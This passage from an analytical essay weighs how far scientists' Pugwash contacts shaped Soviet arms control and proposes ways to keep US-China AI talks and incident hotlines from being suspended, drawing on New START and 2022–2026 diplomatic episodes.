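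A case study, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tests each step of that story and finds strong evidence for the first. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. The evidence that scientists then changed the leaders' minds is much weaker. The scientists had access to the leadership, but almost no record survives of what they said. According to the study, it is about equally likely that Soviet leaders had already concluded that the defences would not work and would have accepted limits anyway.

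The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose research the study draws on, found a Soviet document that supports the larger claim. His *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) quotes a draft memo of September 1972 from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, who co-chaired a Soviet-American group that grew out of Pugwash. According to the memo, governments had examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in drafting treaties, and it lists six. The memo was internal, so it was not meant to impress Western readers, but an organisation reporting on its first fifteen years had a strong incentive to claim credit.

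Evangelista doubts that the Soviet-American experience will transfer easily to China. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, and he asks whether Chinese scientists have the same access. Contacts between Americans and Chinese are much more common than those between Americans and Soviets were, so a single series of meetings may matter less.

### Making channels last

Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and MacCarthy and Schonander also want a regular schedule. New START's protocol set a strict deadline, requiring the treaty's commission to meet within 45 days of the date a party requested. Yet in November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting in Cairo the day before it was due to start, then refused to set a new date (Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*). Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that arms control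 was not "immune" to other events (Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible*).

A calendar helps more when neglect is the problem. Because the Geneva delegations set no date for a second round, both governments could let it lapse without either having to cancel it openly. The missing session of November 2026 suggests that a target month is not enough.

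Crisis lines are the strongest candidates for protection. Two governments could agree in writing to keep a line open whatever happens to their other talks, as the US-Russian launch notices continued in practice. China-US Focus doubts the value of an AI incident hotline because of past problems with US-Chinese crisis communication, and China has left American calls unanswered. Xiao suggests starting instead with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Suspending a contact between two technical agencies would attract little attention, so neither government would gain much from it.

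To avoid another mismatch, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that the United States match the seniority of China's officials and send technical experts from its own agencies. This would help only if the two sides agreed on the agenda beforehand, because otherwise a larger delegation would repeat the same argument. Engineers could compare testing methods in another room while diplomats discussed trade complaints.

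MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep chip controls out of the AI talks. Separate tracks let a government suspend some talks and keep others if it wants to, but the evidence that they protect talks is mixed. When China suspended arms control consultations in July 2024, its military talks continued, and the Lima statement on AI followed four months later. But in August 2022 China cut eight tracks on one day. The Biden administration also tried to separate arms control from the war in Ukraine, according to IntelliNews' *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*, but Russia refused.

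Xiao's simpler request is that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. In November 2026, Washington tightened chip controls three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead, but a lower-level one might have been easier to cancel.

All of these remedies assume that governments want channels that are hard to cut, but a government may value a channel partly because it can suspend it. Suspending talks shows anger without moving military forces. It also lets Beijing put pressure on Washington, and that pressure grows the more Washington insists that the talks matter. A government may also be more willing to start talks that it knows it can leave.

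This argument has some merit, but suspension does not reliably replace more dangerous acts. In August 2022 China both cancelled the military talks and held the exercises. The argument also applies better to meetings between senior officials, which attract attention, than to a duty officer's line. Governments could leave the meetings open to suspension and exempt the line. The September 2026 texts announced the US-China AI dialogue and the incident channel together but do not specify whether the channel would stay open if either government suspended the dialogue.
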